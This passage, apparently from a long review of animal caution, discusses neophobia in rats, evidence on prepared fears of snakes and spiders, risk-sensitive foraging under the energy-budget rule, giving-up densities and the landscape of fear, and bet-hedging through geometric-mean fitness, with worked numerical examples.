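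Cowan's rats are harder to explain because they avoided an object in a familiar place and ignored the same object in a new one, although its resemblance to anything they feared had not changed. The total amount of novelty doesn't explain this either, because it was greater when the place was also new. The rats seem to have reacted to a change in a place they knew. Dorfman and colleagues could reply that rats judge an object together with its setting, but they would then have to explain why the familiar setting made it more frightening.

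Sheldon (1969) found that rats at first preferred a familiar object to a new one, then preferred the new one once they were used to their surroundings. When the researcher added more novelty, they tended to prefer the familiar object again. This suggests that animals like moderate novelty and avoid too much. In the raindrop model, the first switch could mean that the rats had stopped fearing the room, but the switch back is harder to explain, because nothing bad had happened to them.

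The laboratory-reared descendants of wild rats had no bad experiences to generalize from, so Dorfman and colleagues attribute the caution of such animals to inborn fears. But a marble does not look much like a rat's natural enemies. An inborn fear broad enough to cover marbles would be hard to distinguish from a fear of unfamiliar things in general.

Researchers could separate the two ideas by frightening animals with one cue and then presenting new cues that resemble it less and less. If animals generalize from past dangers, their caution should fade as the resemblance does. If danger makes them wary of anything unfamiliar, their caution should not fade.

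Another test is to compare how nocturnal animals respond to a new object on bright and dark nights. Many of these animals are in more danger under a full moon, when predators can see them. Dorfman and colleagues predict that they will avoid the object equally on both nights, because a few hours of moonlight do not change what an animal has learned to fear. An animal that weighed the current danger should be more careful on the bright night.

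### Getting used to something new

An animal's avoidance of a harmless new object usually weakens over time, which psychologists call habituation. Calhoun's wild rats kept returning to the object before their fear had passed, and their contact with it gradually increased. Mice approach new objects in a similar way.

Approaching in stages lets an animal learn before it takes the full risk. Suppose one new object in ten is a hidden predator, and that a predator gives itself away in any given minute half the time. After five quiet minutes, the chance that the object is a predator has fallen from 10% to

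(0.1 × 0.5⁵) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9) = 0.35%

A bird that waits five minutes before it feeds gets a high neophobia score, but it may have spent those minutes exploring by sight. A cautious animal can also escape the pessimist's trap in the bandit problem this way, since it can often learn about an object without touching it.

The delay alone does not show whether an animal is gathering information in this way. In Wallace and Barnett's maze, after rats first entered an arm with the object, they visited it as often and for as long as they had before the object appeared. This looks more like a sudden change of mind than gradual exploration. But the equipment recorded a visit only after a rat had squeezed past the object and touched it, so it may have missed many shorter approaches.

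Waiting and watching work only if the danger eventually becomes apparent. A poisoned pellet looks the same after an hour, so a rat has to taste a little of it to learn anything. A trap gives no warning, and a rat can't test it in a small, safer amount. A rat that gets used to the sight of a trap is in more danger than one that never goes near it.

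## Fears tied to particular hazards

Neophobia can protect an animal from dangers it knows nothing about, but it also makes the animal wary of harmless new objects, such as marbles. A fear of snakes is less restrictive because the animal can still approach these objects. But the animal must know that snakes are dangerous, and learning this by being bitten is risky. Evolution may supply some of this knowledge, either as an innate fear or as a readiness to learn some fears more easily than others.

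### What rats blame for pain and illness

Until the 1960s, most learning theorists assumed that an animal could link any signal with any consequence about equally well, as long as it noticed both. John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this in 1966. They gave rats sweet water from a tube that set off a light and a noise when licked. Some rats then received electric shocks, while others became ill from X-rays or a drug. Later, they offered the rats sweet water without the light and noise, and plain water with them. Garcia (1981) reports that the shocked rats avoided the plain water with the light and noise but not the sweet water, while the rats that had been ill avoided only the sweet water.

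Equal learning cannot explain this reversal. Suppose that

avoidance = how noticeable the signal is × how bad the consequence is

If taste scores 3 for noticeability and the light and noise score 2, rats should avoid the taste more after either illness or shock. Making the illness worse would increase their avoidance of both signals in the same proportion. No choice of scores can explain why the rats avoided the taste more after illness but the light and noise more after shock, so they must have found some pairs of events easier to connect than others.

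Several journals rejected the paper, so Garcia's team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a certain size, and illness made them avoid a certain taste.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. Without them, the results might only show that illness makes rats wary of any strong taste for a while, and that shock makes them wary of lights and noises, even if they haven't linked these to the illness or shock. Adult rats could also have learned from experience that stomach trouble follows food. But in *Selective Associations in One-Day-Old Rats*, Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found a similar pattern in newborns, which linked illness with taste and shock with the texture of a surface.

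Rats can learn to avoid a taste even if they fall ill several hours later, whereas most other learning requires the signal and the consequence to come close together. This suits an animal that eats many things, since poison takes time to work. The rat only needs a tendency to associate illness with what it tasted, not inborn knowledge of which foods are poisonous, so it can also learn to avoid poisons that no rat has met before.

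### Preparedness

People are also more often terrified of snakes, spiders and heights than of hammers, knives or electrical outlets, although they may be at least as likely to have a bad experience with the latter. In *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971, republished 2016), Martin Seligman argued that phobias are cases of "prepared" learning, which is "selective, highly resistant to extinction, probably noncognitive" and possible after a single experience. Extinction is the fading of a learned fear when the feared thing keeps appearing without harm, and "noncognitive" means that reasoning has little effect on the fear. On this theory, evolution favoured people who quickly learned to fear things that had endangered their ancestors.

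Being prepared to fear snakes differs from being born afraid of them. A child with an inborn fear would recoil from the first snake she saw. A child who was only prepared to fear snakes might reach for it, but one fright would make her afraid of snakes, while a hammer might have to hurt her several times before she feared it. Her fear of snakes might also outlast her fear of hammers if neither hurt her again. Alternatively, a child might just spot snakes sooner and look at them longer, without any fear. Experiments on these possibilities have had quite different results.

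### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild usually fear snakes, while those raised in laboratories usually do not. Michael Cook, Susan Mineka and colleagues had found that most laboratory-raised monkeys became intensely afraid of snakes after watching a wild-raised monkey react to one. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would pick up other fears as easily. They filmed two monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a large toy one, then edited the films so that the same reactions appeared to be to smaller toy snakes or silk flowers.

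In the first experiment, 22 laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one of two versions of the films over 12 sessions. Both versions also showed monkeys calmly reaching over wooden blocks for food. In the second experiment, 20 monkeys saw films with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Before and after the films, the researchers measured how long each monkey took to reach over the real objects for food, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Before the films, all the groups reached quickly.

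| What the filmed monkeys seemed to fear | What the viewers feared afterwards |
|---|---|
| Toy snakes | Toy snakes |
| Flowers | Nothing |
| A toy crocodile, but not a toy rabbit | The crocodile |
| A toy rabbit, but not a toy crocodile | Nothing |

The second experiment also tested whether seeing a frightened monkey makes viewers warier of reptiles in general. If it did, the monkeys in the last group should have become afraid of the crocodile, because they had seen both the crocodile and the frightened monkey. They did not, so the viewers must have connected the fear with the object that seemed to cause it. In a companion experiment where filmed flowers and toy snakes signalled a reward, monkeys learned about both roughly as fast, so the flowers were not simply too dull to learn about.

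This is strong evidence that monkeys learn some fears more easily than others, since the viewers had no earlier experience of snakes, flowers, crocodiles or rabbits. It is weaker evidence for Seligman's evolutionary explanation. Cook and Mineka acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of crocodiles preying on rhesus monkeys, and suggest that the monkeys may fear crocodiles because they look like snakes. They propose testing whether monkeys learn to fear turtles, which never hunted them, and testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes. The filmed monkeys were also reacting to snakes even when the video showed a flower, so if monkeys react differently to different dangers, their behaviour may not have suited the object shown.

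### Does fear of snakes last longer in people?

In the 1970s, the psychologist Arne Öhman and colleagues showed people pictures of snakes and spiders, or of harmless things such as flowers and mushrooms, and followed some pictures with a mild electric shock. They measured people's reactions by how well their skin conducted electricity, which changes with sweating. People learned to react to both kinds of picture at about the same speed, but the reaction to snakes and spiders lasted longer once the shocks stopped. People may have learned too quickly with all the pictures for a difference in speed to show.

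Unlike the monkeys, these people had heard about snakes all their lives, and sweating can reflect attention as well as fear. Lovibond (1993), in *Resistance to Extinction of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, examined another explanation, selective sensitization. Nervousness about shocks may bring out a wariness of snakes that people already had, making them react more strongly. Their reaction could then last longer without any special readiness to learn to fear snakes.

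The finding itself has also been hard to repeat. In 2018, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments with 1,887 participants and found that reactions to snakes and spiders clearly lasted longer in only 10 of them. They concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of phobias.

In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objects that counting successes and failures ignores experiment size. Small experiments often miss a real but weak effect. After correcting what looked like errors in the review and treating six related experiments as one test, Del Giudice counted 11 successes in 26 tests. The successes also included more very low p-values than one would expect if there were no effect and researchers had published only lucky results.

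The effect seems to be small, though. Del Giudice excluded the experiments by Öhman's group and estimated that it accounts for about 1.2% of the relevant variation in people's reactions. A typical experiment with 54 participants would detect an effect of that size between 27% and 54% of the time, depending on how consistent each person's reactions were. To detect it 80% of the time, researchers would need 100 to 230 participants.

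In Del Giudice's table, all eight tests published by 1981 succeeded, but only three of the 18 published later did. If each early test had a 54% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 0.7% of the time (0.54⁸). Either the early experiments were better at producing the effect, or some failures went unpublished. The later results are what one would expect if the effect were very weak or perhaps absent.

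Experiments have also given little support to Seligman's suggestion that prepared fears resist reasoning. When experimenters used shocks to teach people to fear pictures of guns, snakes and spiders and then told them that the shocks were over, fear of the guns weakened about as much as fear of the snakes and spiders.

The monkey experiments provide better evidence for preparedness than the human ones do, but they support a different part of the theory. The monkeys learned to fear some objects and not others, whereas the human experiments mostly concern how long a fear lasts. Del Giudice accepts that the human effect may be too weak to explain phobias.

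### What infants show

Infants have had less time than adults to hear that snakes and spiders are dangerous. In *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017) showed 6-month-olds pictures matched for colour, size and brightness, and measured their pupils, which widen with arousal. In 16 infants, pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. In the same infants, the average was 0.16 mm for both snakes and fish. When the researchers showed snakes to one new group of 16 and fish to another, the average was 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish (p = 0.04).

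Infants' different responses to spiders and flowers could mean that animals excite them more than plants do. Comparing snakes with fish avoids this problem, but that comparison showed a difference only between two small, separate groups of infants. In a commentary on *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, Denzer (2018) disputes the data and the conclusion, and criticizes the researchers for assuming an ancestral threat without offering zoological or fossil evidence for it.

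Infants' pupils widen at interesting things as well as frightening ones, so wider pupils do not show that an infant is afraid. Hoehl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which infants aged 6 to 9 months startled less while watching snakes than while watching elephants, which is hard to explain if snakes frightened them. Other studies have found that infants detect snakes and spiders faster or look at them longer. This extra attention could make it easier to learn to fear these animals later, but the infants may just find them interesting.

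Cook and Mineka found that rhesus monkeys reached calmly over toy snakes although they had never had a chance to get used to snakes. This counts against an inborn fear of snakes in rhesus monkeys, though some researchers have suggested that people are born afraid of snakes and spiders and usually lose the fear through harmless encounters. Dorfman and colleagues note that young rats do have an inborn fear of the smell of fox urine.

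### When the hazard is new

A fear shaped by old dangers may be useless against a new one. Marine iguanas lived on the Galápagos Islands for millions of years with almost no predators, until people brought cats and dogs about 150 years ago. Thomas Rödl and colleagues report in *Tameness and Stress Physiology in a Predator-Naive Island Species Confronted with Novel Predation Threat* (2007) that iguanas with no experience of such threats showed no rise in stress hormones when researchers chased them. After some experience, the iguanas showed a stress response and became warier, but they still fled too late, with roughly a tenth of the wariness they would need to escape the new predators.

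Even a flexible way of learning can fail against a new hazard. Many modern rat poisons take several days to make a rat ill. By then the rat has eaten many other things and often returned to the bait, so blaming a recent taste no longer protects it.

Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, argue that evolution has left people with too much fear of old dangers, such as snakes, and too little of new ones, such as cars. In a small early experiment with 45 people, Hugdahl and Kärker (1981) found that learned reactions to snakes and spiders outlasted those to electrical outlets.

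Modern dangers can also provoke a strong reaction. Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, measured the skin responses of 119 adults, each of whom saw pictures of one kind of threat mixed with pictures of leaves. People responded most often to heights, followed by venomous snakes, firearms and airborne disease, and all four produced more responses than leaves. Ancestral threats produced only slightly more responses than modern ones. Pictures that frightened people more were more likely to produce a response, whether the threat was ancestral or modern.

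People's weak fear of cars may also have more to do with experience than with evolution. Someone who has ridden safely in a car thousands of times has had many chances to lose any fear of cars.

Neophobia can protect an animal from some dangers that its specific fears miss, but it also makes the animal avoid many harmless things. Suppose an island bird meets 100 unfamiliar things in a season: a snake, a newly introduced cat and 98 harmless things, five of which look like snakes. The bird loses 1 unit of food on average when it avoids a harmless thing, and the equivalent of D units when it approaches a dangerous one. A bird that fears only snakes loses 5 + D, because it avoids the five lookalikes but approaches the cat. A bird that avoids everything new loses 98. Neophobia is therefore better if D is more than 93, which is likely if the cat can kill the bird. If a harmless thing replaces the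 cat, the bird that fears only snakes loses 5 and the neophobic bird loses 99.

The advantage also lasts only until the bird gets used to the cat, as a rat can get used to the sight of a trap. Cars and electrical outlets pose the same problem for people, because they are too recent for us to have evolved a fear of them, and we see them so often that their novelty no longer frightens us.

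## Foraging under the risk of starvation and predation

Fear of snakes or of new things protects an animal only if it still gets enough to eat. A small bird in winter can starve in a single night, and the best food may be where a hawk can catch the bird. Biologists have therefore studied when animals should gamble on uncertain food, and how much food they give up to stay safe.

### The energy-budget rule

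Suppose a bird can feed in two places that yield the same amount on average, but one is steady and the other varies. The bird knows the odds, so it faces risk rather than ambiguity. In 1981, David Stephens showed that the better choice depends on how much food the bird needs by nightfall to survive the night. It should choose the steady place if the average yield is enough, and the variable place if it isn't, because then only an above-average yield will keep it alive. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

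Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the calculation for a bird whose reserves at dusk follow a bell curve:

chance of surviving the night = 1 − Φ((need − average) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a bird that needs 10 units of food, the chances of survival are:

| Average | Steady food (standard deviation 1) | Variable food (standard deviation 4) |
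|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 31% |
| 12 | 98% | 69% |

The choice matters much less when the bird is far from the threshold. At an average of 20, the variable food still gives it a 99.4% chance of survival. Lim and colleagues argue that a well-fed animal therefore has little reason to avoid variable food, and that an experiment in which it shows no preference does not refute the rule. This is reasonable, but it means researchers can test the rule properly only if they know how close their animals are to starving.

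### Caraco's juncos

In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) tested the idea on four birds that weighed about 19 grams each. In an aviary at 10°C, a junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the rest of the day.

Caraco then withheld food and controlled how fast the birds could eat afterwards. Some birds went one hour without food and then got 120 seeds an hour, which would give them 900 by dusk. Others went four hours without food and then got 60 an hour, which would give them only 270. The birds chose between a dish that always held the same number of seeds and one that held a varying number, for example three seeds versus an equal chance of none or six. They had 24 trials to learn what the dishes held and then made 25 choices. Caraco counted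 a preference if a bird chose the same dish at least 18 times.

Birds on course to get 900 seeds preferred the steady dish in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable dish in 2. Birds on course to get 270 preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20 experiments. In 30 more experiments, where the birds could get almost exactly what they needed, they most often showed no preference.

The birds followed the rule closely, but gambling could hardly have helped the hungry ones. The larger serving was never more than twice the average, so even a junco that got it every time would have collected at most 540 seeds, short of the 602-seed threshold. A bird can lose some weight and survive, so the real threshold may have been lower. But small gambles also even out over a day. If a bird takes 90 servings of zero or six seeds, its total has a standard deviation of only about 28 seeds. The juncos may have had a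 general tendency to gamble when food was scarce, which would help more in places where survival depends on a few large finds.

Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, describes a similar experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, which chose between three seeds and an even chance of none or six. At 19°C, three seeds per trial met their needs, and they preferred the certain three. At 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, they preferred the gamble.

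### Mixed results in other animals

In 1996, Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including insects, fish, birds and mammals. Most of the studies found that variability affected the animals' choices. Hungry animals tended to gamble more, as the rule predicts, but overall support for the rule was weak. Animals usually avoided variable amounts of food or were indifferent to them, but almost always preferred variable waiting times, which the rule does not obviously explain.

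A later review by Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found that only 10 of 35 studies reported the predicted switch between steady and variable amounts, according to Houston and Rosenström's *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (2023).

Lim and colleagues point out that the failures tended to involve larger species, which are less likely to starve overnight. But size can't fully explain the failures, because a laboratory mouse weighs little more than a junco. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice were indifferent to variability, while hungry or thirsty ones avoided it. The mice may not have been close to starving, but their preference shifted in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

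The rule also leaves out breeding. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive and 14 to breed. A steady 12 keeps it alive but never lets it breed. An even chance of 10 or 14 keeps it alive and lets it breed half the time, while an even chance of 6 or 18 also lets it breed half the time but kills it the other half. The moderate gamble is best, and wild rufous hummingbirds did prefer food of intermediate variability in one experiment. This example still covers only one season, whereas evolution depends on how a lineage fares over generations.

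### Perception and learning

Animals might avoid food sources that vary in amount because of how they remember them. According to scalar utility theory, an animal's errors in remembering an amount of food grow in proportion to that amount. When choosing, the animal recalls one amount for each option and takes the option with the larger amount.

Suppose one dish always holds 3 seeds and the other is equally likely to hold 1 or 5, and that the error in the animal's memory has a standard deviation of 40% of the amount, a value researchers have estimated for starlings. When the animal recalls the single seed, the remembered amount exceeds its memory of the steady dish only 6% of the time. When it recalls the 5 seeds, which it remembers less precisely, the remembered amount is larger 80% of the time. The animal therefore chooses the variable dish in about 43% of trials, although both dishes give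 the same average. If the numbers are waiting times, the animal prefers the smaller one and chooses the variable option 57% of the time. The theory can thus explain both the common aversion to variable amounts and the common preference for variable delays without any threat of starvation.

But it cannot explain why juncos switched to the variable dish when they were hungry. Houston and Rosenström also note that it always predicts a preference for steady food over two equally likely amounts with the same average. Yet they list studies in which pigeons, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchins, macaques, Siberian jays and people preferred the variable option.

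Learning can also produce preferences that look like attitudes to risk. An animal that gives more weight to recent meals will overvalue a variable dish after a lucky run and undervalue it after an unlucky one. In the wild, an animal may then avoid the variable food after an unlucky run and so not learn that it undervalues it, which is the hot stove effect. Experimenters limit this problem by making animals sample both dishes, as Caraco did.

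An animal's choice after a loss may help to separate these explanations. A bird that gambles because it is short of food needs food even more after finding an empty dish, so under the energy-budget rule it should keep gambling. Rats and monkeys, however, often return to a variable option after a win and leave it after a loss. Houston and Rosenström recommend studying such sequences of choices because averages don't show them.

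### Why macaques gamble at a screen

Macaques usually gamble in laboratory tasks. Heilbronner and Hayden argue that the energy-budget rule cannot explain this, because the monkeys are in no danger of starving and their wins and losses even out over hundreds of gambles a day. A typical drink is about one two-thousandth of a monkey's daily intake. When the researchers lengthened the pause between gambles to 90 seconds, two macaques that had preferred to gamble became indifferent. With short pauses, a monkey that loses can expect to win again soon.

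A special liking for large drinks does not fully explain the gambling either, because macaques preferred an unpredictable option to one that alternated regularly between the same large and small drinks. Heilbronner and Hayden suggest that the monkeys' curiosity about results also contributes.

Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019), in *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*, let three macaques move around a large cage with a juice feeder in each corner. Two steady feeders gave 2 ml at the first press of a lever and slightly less at each further press. The other two randomly gave 1 ml more or 1 ml less than the steady ones, with a minimum of 0 ml. Each feeder refilled when the monkey went to another.

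The monkeys went to both kinds of feeder equally often but stayed longer at the steady ones, averaging 9.1, 10.0 and 10.7 presses, compared with 8.2, 8.7 and 9.5 at the risky ones. The risky feeders gave slightly more on average once the juice ran low, so lower returns do not explain the shorter stays. Two of these monkeys had earlier chosen the riskier of two equally good options 67% and 66% of the time in a computer game with drinks of less than a quarter of a millilitre.

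The larger drinks and slower pace of the cage may have made the monkeys more cautious. But drink size alone cannot explain this, because doubling the juice while keeping the variation at 1 ml made them less cautious. All three then stayed longer on average at the risky feeders, and the difference was clear in two of them. The monkeys may have cared how large the variation was compared with the average drink. The computer game and the cage differed in so many ways that the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

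Rats changed in the opposite direction from macaques. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, they spent less time at variable feeding places when travel between places was short, but not when long travel made food harder to get. This fits the energy-budget rule better than the macaques' behaviour does.

### Food that is not worth the danger

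An animal that finds enough food can still be killed by a predator while feeding. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes a simple rule, which is to feed where the risk of death per unit of food is lowest. Suppose a young fish needs 100 units of food. In open water it gets 10 units an hour and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each hour. In the shallows it gets 4 units an hour and the chance is 1 in 5,000. It needs 10 hours in open water, with a total risk of about 1%, or 25 hours in the shallows, with a total risk of about 0.5%. The shallows are safer even though feeding takes longer, and young bluegill sunfish move there when largemouth bass are around. But if the fish would starve unless it got its 100 units within 12 hours, it would have to risk the open water.

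Joel Brown found a way to measure how much animals give up for safety, in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition* (1988). As an animal eats, the remaining food becomes harder to find. The amount left when the animal stops is the giving-up density, and an animal that forages optimally should stop when

harvest rate = energy cost + predation cost + missed-opportunity cost

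The last term is the value of whatever else the animal could be doing.

Suppose a gerbil finds one seed a minute for every ten seeds left in a tray of sand. Digging uses the energy of 2 seeds a minute, and the gerbil could gain the equivalent of 1 seed a minute elsewhere. In a safe place, it should leave when 30 seeds remain. In the open, an owl has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing it each minute. How long it should stay there depends on how much it values its life compared with a seed. If its life is worth 30,000 seeds, the danger is equivalent to losing 3 seeds a minute, and it should leave when 60 remain. If it is so hungry that each seed is worth three times as much, the danger is equivalent to losing only 1 seed a minute, and it should leave when 40 remain.

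Real gerbils behave in roughly this way. In *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment*, gerbils in a large outdoor aviary left more food behind when barn owls were present. Gerbils that had received extra food, and so had less need to take risks, also reacted more strongly to owls on the following night.

Ecologists usually put out identical food trays in different places. *Shrub cover homogenizes small mammals' activity and perceived predation risk* explains that this makes missed opportunities equal across the area, so the leftovers show where animals feel safer. *Asymmetrical predation intensity produces divergent antipredator behaviours in primary and secondary prey* reports a field experiment in which dusky-footed woodrats left twice as much food in mature forest as in young forest. In mature forest they ate more from safe trays than from risky ones, but in young forest they did not.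 This suggests that the woodrats left more food in mature forest because of danger, since a smaller appetite would have affected both kinds of tray.

The measure is imperfect because the amount of food left also depends on how many animals visit. Woodrats left less food where other woodrats had spent longer at the trays.

### The landscape of fear

A landscape of fear is a map of how dangerous each place seems to an animal. John Laundré, Lucina Hernández and Kelly Altendorf popularized the term in 2001 after watching elk and bison in Yellowstone National Park, where wolves had returned in 1995 after decades of absence. By the second year, female elk with calves in areas with wolves spent about 48% of their time looking out for danger, while male elk stayed at about 12%.

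Such fear can affect a population even if predators kill nothing. Liana Zanette and colleagues played predator calls to wild song sparrows on islands off British Columbia throughout a breeding season (*Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year*, 2011). Other sparrows heard the calls of harmless animals. Electric fences and nets kept real predators away from the nests. Sparrows that heard predator calls laid fewer eggs, fewer of those eggs hatched, and more of the nestlings died, so they produced 40% fewer offspring that year. The parents also spent less time on the nest and brought food less often, which helps explain the losses.

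In a longer experiment published in 2022, Marek Allen, Michael Clinchy and Zanette found that sparrows that heard predators raised 53% fewer young that survived to join the breeding population. Zanette's group also found that raccoons spent 66% less time feeding on the shore during a month of barking dog recordings than during recordings of seals and sea lions, and that crabs and fish became more common there.

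Because the researchers controlled the sounds and protected the nests, these experiments show that fear alone can reduce breeding. They are less informative about how much fear matters in nature, where predators may call less often and prey have other clues to the predators' location.

### Elk and wolves in Yellowstone

William Ripple and Robert Beschta proposed that Yellowstone's wolves had helped young trees recover by frightening elk away from dangerous places (*Wolves and the Ecology of Fear*, 2004). But wolves also kill elk, which leaves fewer to eat the trees. To separate the two effects, Matthew Kauffman, Jedediah Brodie and Erik Jules compared aspens inside and outside fences in places where the danger from wolves differed (*Are Wolves Saving Yellowstone's Aspen?*, 2010). Elk damaged the unfenced aspens just as much in places where the elk were more likely to be killed by wolves.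 This is strong evidence that fear was not protecting these aspens, although it does not rule out an effect on other plants.

Researchers also disagree about whether wolves reduce breeding in elk. Scott Creel and colleagues reported in 2007 that elk had lower levels of progesterone, a pregnancy hormone, and fewer calves where there were more wolves per elk. Arthur Middleton and colleagues tracked both species and found in 2013 that elk moved more and became more watchful when wolves came within a kilometre. But wolves came that close only about once every nine days, even in dangerous areas, and elk that met wolves more often were no thinner and no less likely to be pregnant.

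Elk may avoid much of the harm that fear can cause by timing their movements. Michel Kohl and colleagues (2018) found that elk used dangerous places mainly when wolves were less active. The sparrows in Zanette's experiments, surrounded by loudspeakers, had no such safe period, which may be one reason fear reduced their breeding so clearly.

### Known and unknown danger

Animals avoid both known dangers and unfamiliar things. An elk might leave a meadow at dawn because wolves hunt there, while a rat might avoid a marble because it knows nothing about it. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from leftover food alone, since an animal might leave seeds in a tray either because owls hunt nearby or because the tray is strange. To separate these causes, they can let animals get used to the trays before adding a sign of a particular predator.

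In *Identifying the most effective behavioural assays and predator cues* (2018), Christopher Jolly and colleagues gave northern quolls, which are small Australian marsupials, a choice of food trays with different smells. Mainland quolls avoided the smells of cats and dingoes, but quolls from an island without these predators, where their ancestors had lived for only 13 generations, did not. The mainland quolls' captive-born offspring also avoided the smells though they had never met a cat or dingo, so an animal can recognize a danger it has not experienced.

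The difference between known and unknown danger matters most when an animal can return to a place many times. Suppose a mouse knows from reliable signs that one meadow carries a 1% chance of death each night. Another meadow, as far as the mouse can tell, is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 2% chance. For a single night, the risk is the same in both. Over many nights, the mouse would benefit from learning whether the second meadow is safe, but feeding there is a poor way to find out. Surviving one night lowers the chance that the meadow is dangerous only from 50% to 49.5%. The mouse would need 109 safe nights to be 90% sure that the meadow was safe, and if the meadow was dangerous, the mouse would have an 89% chance of dying within that time.

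## Why evolution can favour caution: geometric-mean fitness and bet-hedging

A hungry junco must survive the night, but natural selection also depends on how many descendants it has many generations later. Growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage that doubles in one generation and triples in the next has grown sixfold. If the following generation leaves no offspring, the product is zero and the lineage dies out, however much it had grown.

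### What a lineage experiences over time

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and that animals breed once and then die. A type A lineage multiplies by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one. A type B lineage multiplies by 1.2 every year. In a third lineage, half of each year's offspring are type A and half are type B, so it multiplies by 2.1 or 0.7. For type A, the two kinds of average are

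arithmetic mean = (3 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 1.6

geometric mean = √(3 × 0.2) = 0.77

The geometric mean gives the lineage's long-run growth per year, so biologists call it geometric-mean fitness. Here is what happens to 1,000 animals of each lineage over ten good years and ten bad ones:

| Lineage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Animals after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.6 | 0.77 | 6 |
| Type B | 1.2 | 1.20 | 38,338 |
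| Half A, half B | 1.4 | 1.21 | 47,117 |

Type A has the highest arithmetic mean but is the only type that shrinks. Across a huge number of type A lineages, each with its own run of years, the average size after 20 years would be about 12,000 times the starting size, but a few very lucky lineages would account for most of that. Only about 25% of all the lineages would be larger than when they started, and after 100 years fewer than 3% would be. This growth is non-ergodic, meaning the average over many lineages differs from how a single lineage grows over time.

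Some investors also try to maximize geometric growth, following the Kelly criterion. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* argues that the case for doing so is much stronger in biology, because in finance the criterion suits only investors with one attitude to risk.

### Two ways to hedge

Bet-hedging lowers a lineage's arithmetic-mean fitness but makes its growth steadier. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual takes the safer option, as type B does. In diversified bet-hedging, offspring are spread across options, as in the mixed lineage, so some still take the risky one. A lineage with about 27% type A offspring would do better here than one with an even split, multiplying by 1.25 a year in the long run.

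Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, calculated how much better a gamble must be on average to make up for its variability, which they call an evolutionary risk premium. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a safe option always yields 3 offspring while a risky one yields 2 in bad years. The risky option must yield 4.5 in good years to match the safe one, since 2 × 4.5 = 3 × 3. Its average is then 3.25, so the premium is 0.25. If the risky option yields only 1 in bad years, it must yield 9 in good ones, and the premium rises to 2. If it yields nothing in bad years, no number of offspring in good years is enough.

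### Seeds that wait

The classic example of diversified bet-hedging is a desert plant that lives for one season. Each of its seeds can sprout or stay dormant in the soil for another year. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction should sprout if seeds cannot tell what the year will be like. In the simplest version,

growth in a good year = s × (1 − G) + Y × G

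growth in a bad year = s × (1 − G)

Here G is the fraction of seeds that sprout, s is a dormant seed's chance of surviving the year, and Y is the number of seeds a sprouted seed produces in a good year. In a bad year, a sprouted seed produces none.

Suppose Y is 20, s is 0.8, and good and bad years are equally likely. If every seed sprouts, the arithmetic mean is 10, the highest possible, but the plant goes extinct the first time reproduction fails (Rees 1994). If no seed sprouts, the lineage shrinks by 20% a year. The best fraction of seeds to sprout is 48%, which multiplies the lineage by about 10 in good years and 0.42 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of 2.04. When plants produce very many seeds, the best fraction is close to the chance of a good year, here 50%.

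Evolution favours dormancy only if bad years are severe enough. In this example, if sprouted seeds left more than about 0.41 seeds each in bad years, all seeds should sprout.

Researchers at the Desert Laboratory in Arizona have tested the idea with 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill. Species whose reproduction varied more with rainfall kept more of their seeds dormant, as the theory predicts. Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable then modelled 12 of the desert's species in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2014), and concluded that dormancy was a form of bet-hedging in all of them. A model without competition between plants predicted the actual fraction of dormant seeds poorly, but one with competition predicted it well. Bet-hedging therefore seems to be a benefit of dormancy, but competition also affects how many seeds should stay dormant.

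### Shared and independent risks

Bet-hedging depends on risks that hit nearly a whole population at once, as a bad year does for desert plants. In an example from Brennan and Lo, one action yields 3 offspring in 60% of years and none in the rest, and a second action succeeds only when the first fails. If everyone takes the first action, the population dies out in the first bad year. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60% of its members take the first action and 40% the second, and it multiplies by 1.53 per generation.

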